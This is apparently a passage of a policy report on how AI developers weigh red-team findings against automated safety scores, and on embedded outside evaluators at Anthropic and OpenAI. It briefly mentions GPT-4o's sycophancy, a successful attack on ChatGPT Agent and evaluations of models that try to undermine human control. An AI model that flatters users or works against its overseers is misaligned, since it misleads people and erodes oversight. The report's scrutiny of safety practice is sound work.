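Discounting a finding is the hardest response for outsiders to assess. Google discounted worse automated scores after people had reviewed the flagged answers, and OpenAI discounted its testers' unease about GPT-4o because of good automated results and happy users. Both developers followed the reassuring signal and released the model, although that signal came from human review in Google's case and from metrics in OpenAI's. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, when results on simulated conversations about self-harm got worse and real traffic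 seemed fine. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but if a developer always trusts the reassuring evidence more, running extra tests only makes it more likely to find some.

One remedy is for developers to decide before testing how they will respond to each result. OpenAI's indicative thresholds do this for automated tests of the most severe risks, but its framework has nothing similar for expert findings. Those are harder to specify in advance, but a developer could, for example, commit to adding safeguards if any qualified expert judges that a picture would help a novice make a weapon.

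### Whether one finding should outweigh a good average

Severity is the first reason to let a red-team finding override a good automated score. An average score doesn't reflect how severe each failure is, so a developer who cares much more about some failures than others has to look at those separately.

Attackers also choose their own prompts and repeat what works. The demonstration attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time, and anyone who knew the attack could expect that rate, whatever the agent's average failure rate on prompts the developer chose. Once someone publishes a method, a failure that was rare in testing can become common within a day.

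Some failures fall outside every automated test. OpenAI couldn't have compared testers' worries about GPT-4o with a sycophancy score, because its launch process didn't include one. The average doesn't measure such failures, so it can't conflict with a human finding about one, and a developer who weighs a 99% score against that finding is comparing two unrelated things.

The main argument against is that a red team will object to something in almost any model. If 20 testers each have a 5% chance of wrongly calling an acceptable model unfit for release, the chance that at least one of them does so is

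$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A rule that lets any single tester block a release would then stop most acceptable models. If a second tester with the same 5% error rate had to confirm each objection, and the two testers' mistakes were unrelated, the rule would stop only about 5% of acceptable models. Requiring confirmation helps more here than relying on seniority, because a distinguished expert judging alone can also be wrong.

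Blocking an update also leaves the old model in use, and the old model may be worse. If OpenAI had cancelled Images 2.5 over one bad picture, people would have kept using Images 2.0, which did slightly worse on the same automated test. With GPT-4o, the old version was better, so going back was easy. Developers need to compare the models people could actually be using, so a finding about the new one doesn't help them much until someone tries the same attack on the old one.

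A strong veto could make testing worse. If any finding can delay a launch, the company has a reason to hire fewer testers, give them less time or write a narrower brief.

On balance, one human finding should be enough to delay a release but seldom enough to cancel it. The delay gives someone else time to reproduce the failure, try variations and measure how often it works. If the finding is severe and another tester can reproduce it, it should outweigh any average score, and those who want to release should have to make the case for doing so. If it is only a feeling that something is off, as with GPT-4o, it should justify a few days of targeted testing. A small delay does little harm when the developer can keep the old version running, but much more when the release fixes an urgent fault.

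An employee who helped build the model and wants it to launch is a poor choice to confirm the finding, however honest they are. Some developers have begun to bring in outside reviewers, who are better placed to confirm it if they get enough access.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* because a long report can still be incomplete.

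Which cases become public affects the lessons readers draw from them. OpenAI published its review of the GPT-4o update after millions of people had been able to see the problem. Developers have little reason to publish a case where testers object to an update and nothing visibly goes wrong, or where a model is quietly cancelled after a frightening test. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often human objections turn out to be right, or how often they change a decision.

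Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access to internal information, could fill part of this gap. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". Anthropic brought in outsiders because it can't publish safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

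The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report, and on the evaluators' own announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026):

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
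| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited by agreed rules |
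| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A right to publish is less useful if the developer can remove the evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to late October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers got the estimate, a warning that it was very uncertain, and only part of the evidence for it. They at least knew that evidence was missing, which readers usually can't tell from a system card.

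OpenAI's pilot is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared to fall well short of that, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4 Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo could disclose this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

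One of Transluce's terms is that its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can review release decisions under the Preparedness Framework. The board can reverse those decisions, so a severe finding could affect a release even if the public never reads it. OpenAI says outside assessments have already shaped its deployment decisions and help protect it against confirming its own views.

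Transluce's and Apollo's pilots don't address harmful images, but a much smaller disclosure would help for image generators. OpenAI already records the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. It could extend this to image releases and, without giving attackers anything useful, publish a yearly count of how many times testers advised against a release, how many times the company went ahead anyway, and how many of those releases it later had to fix or withdraw.
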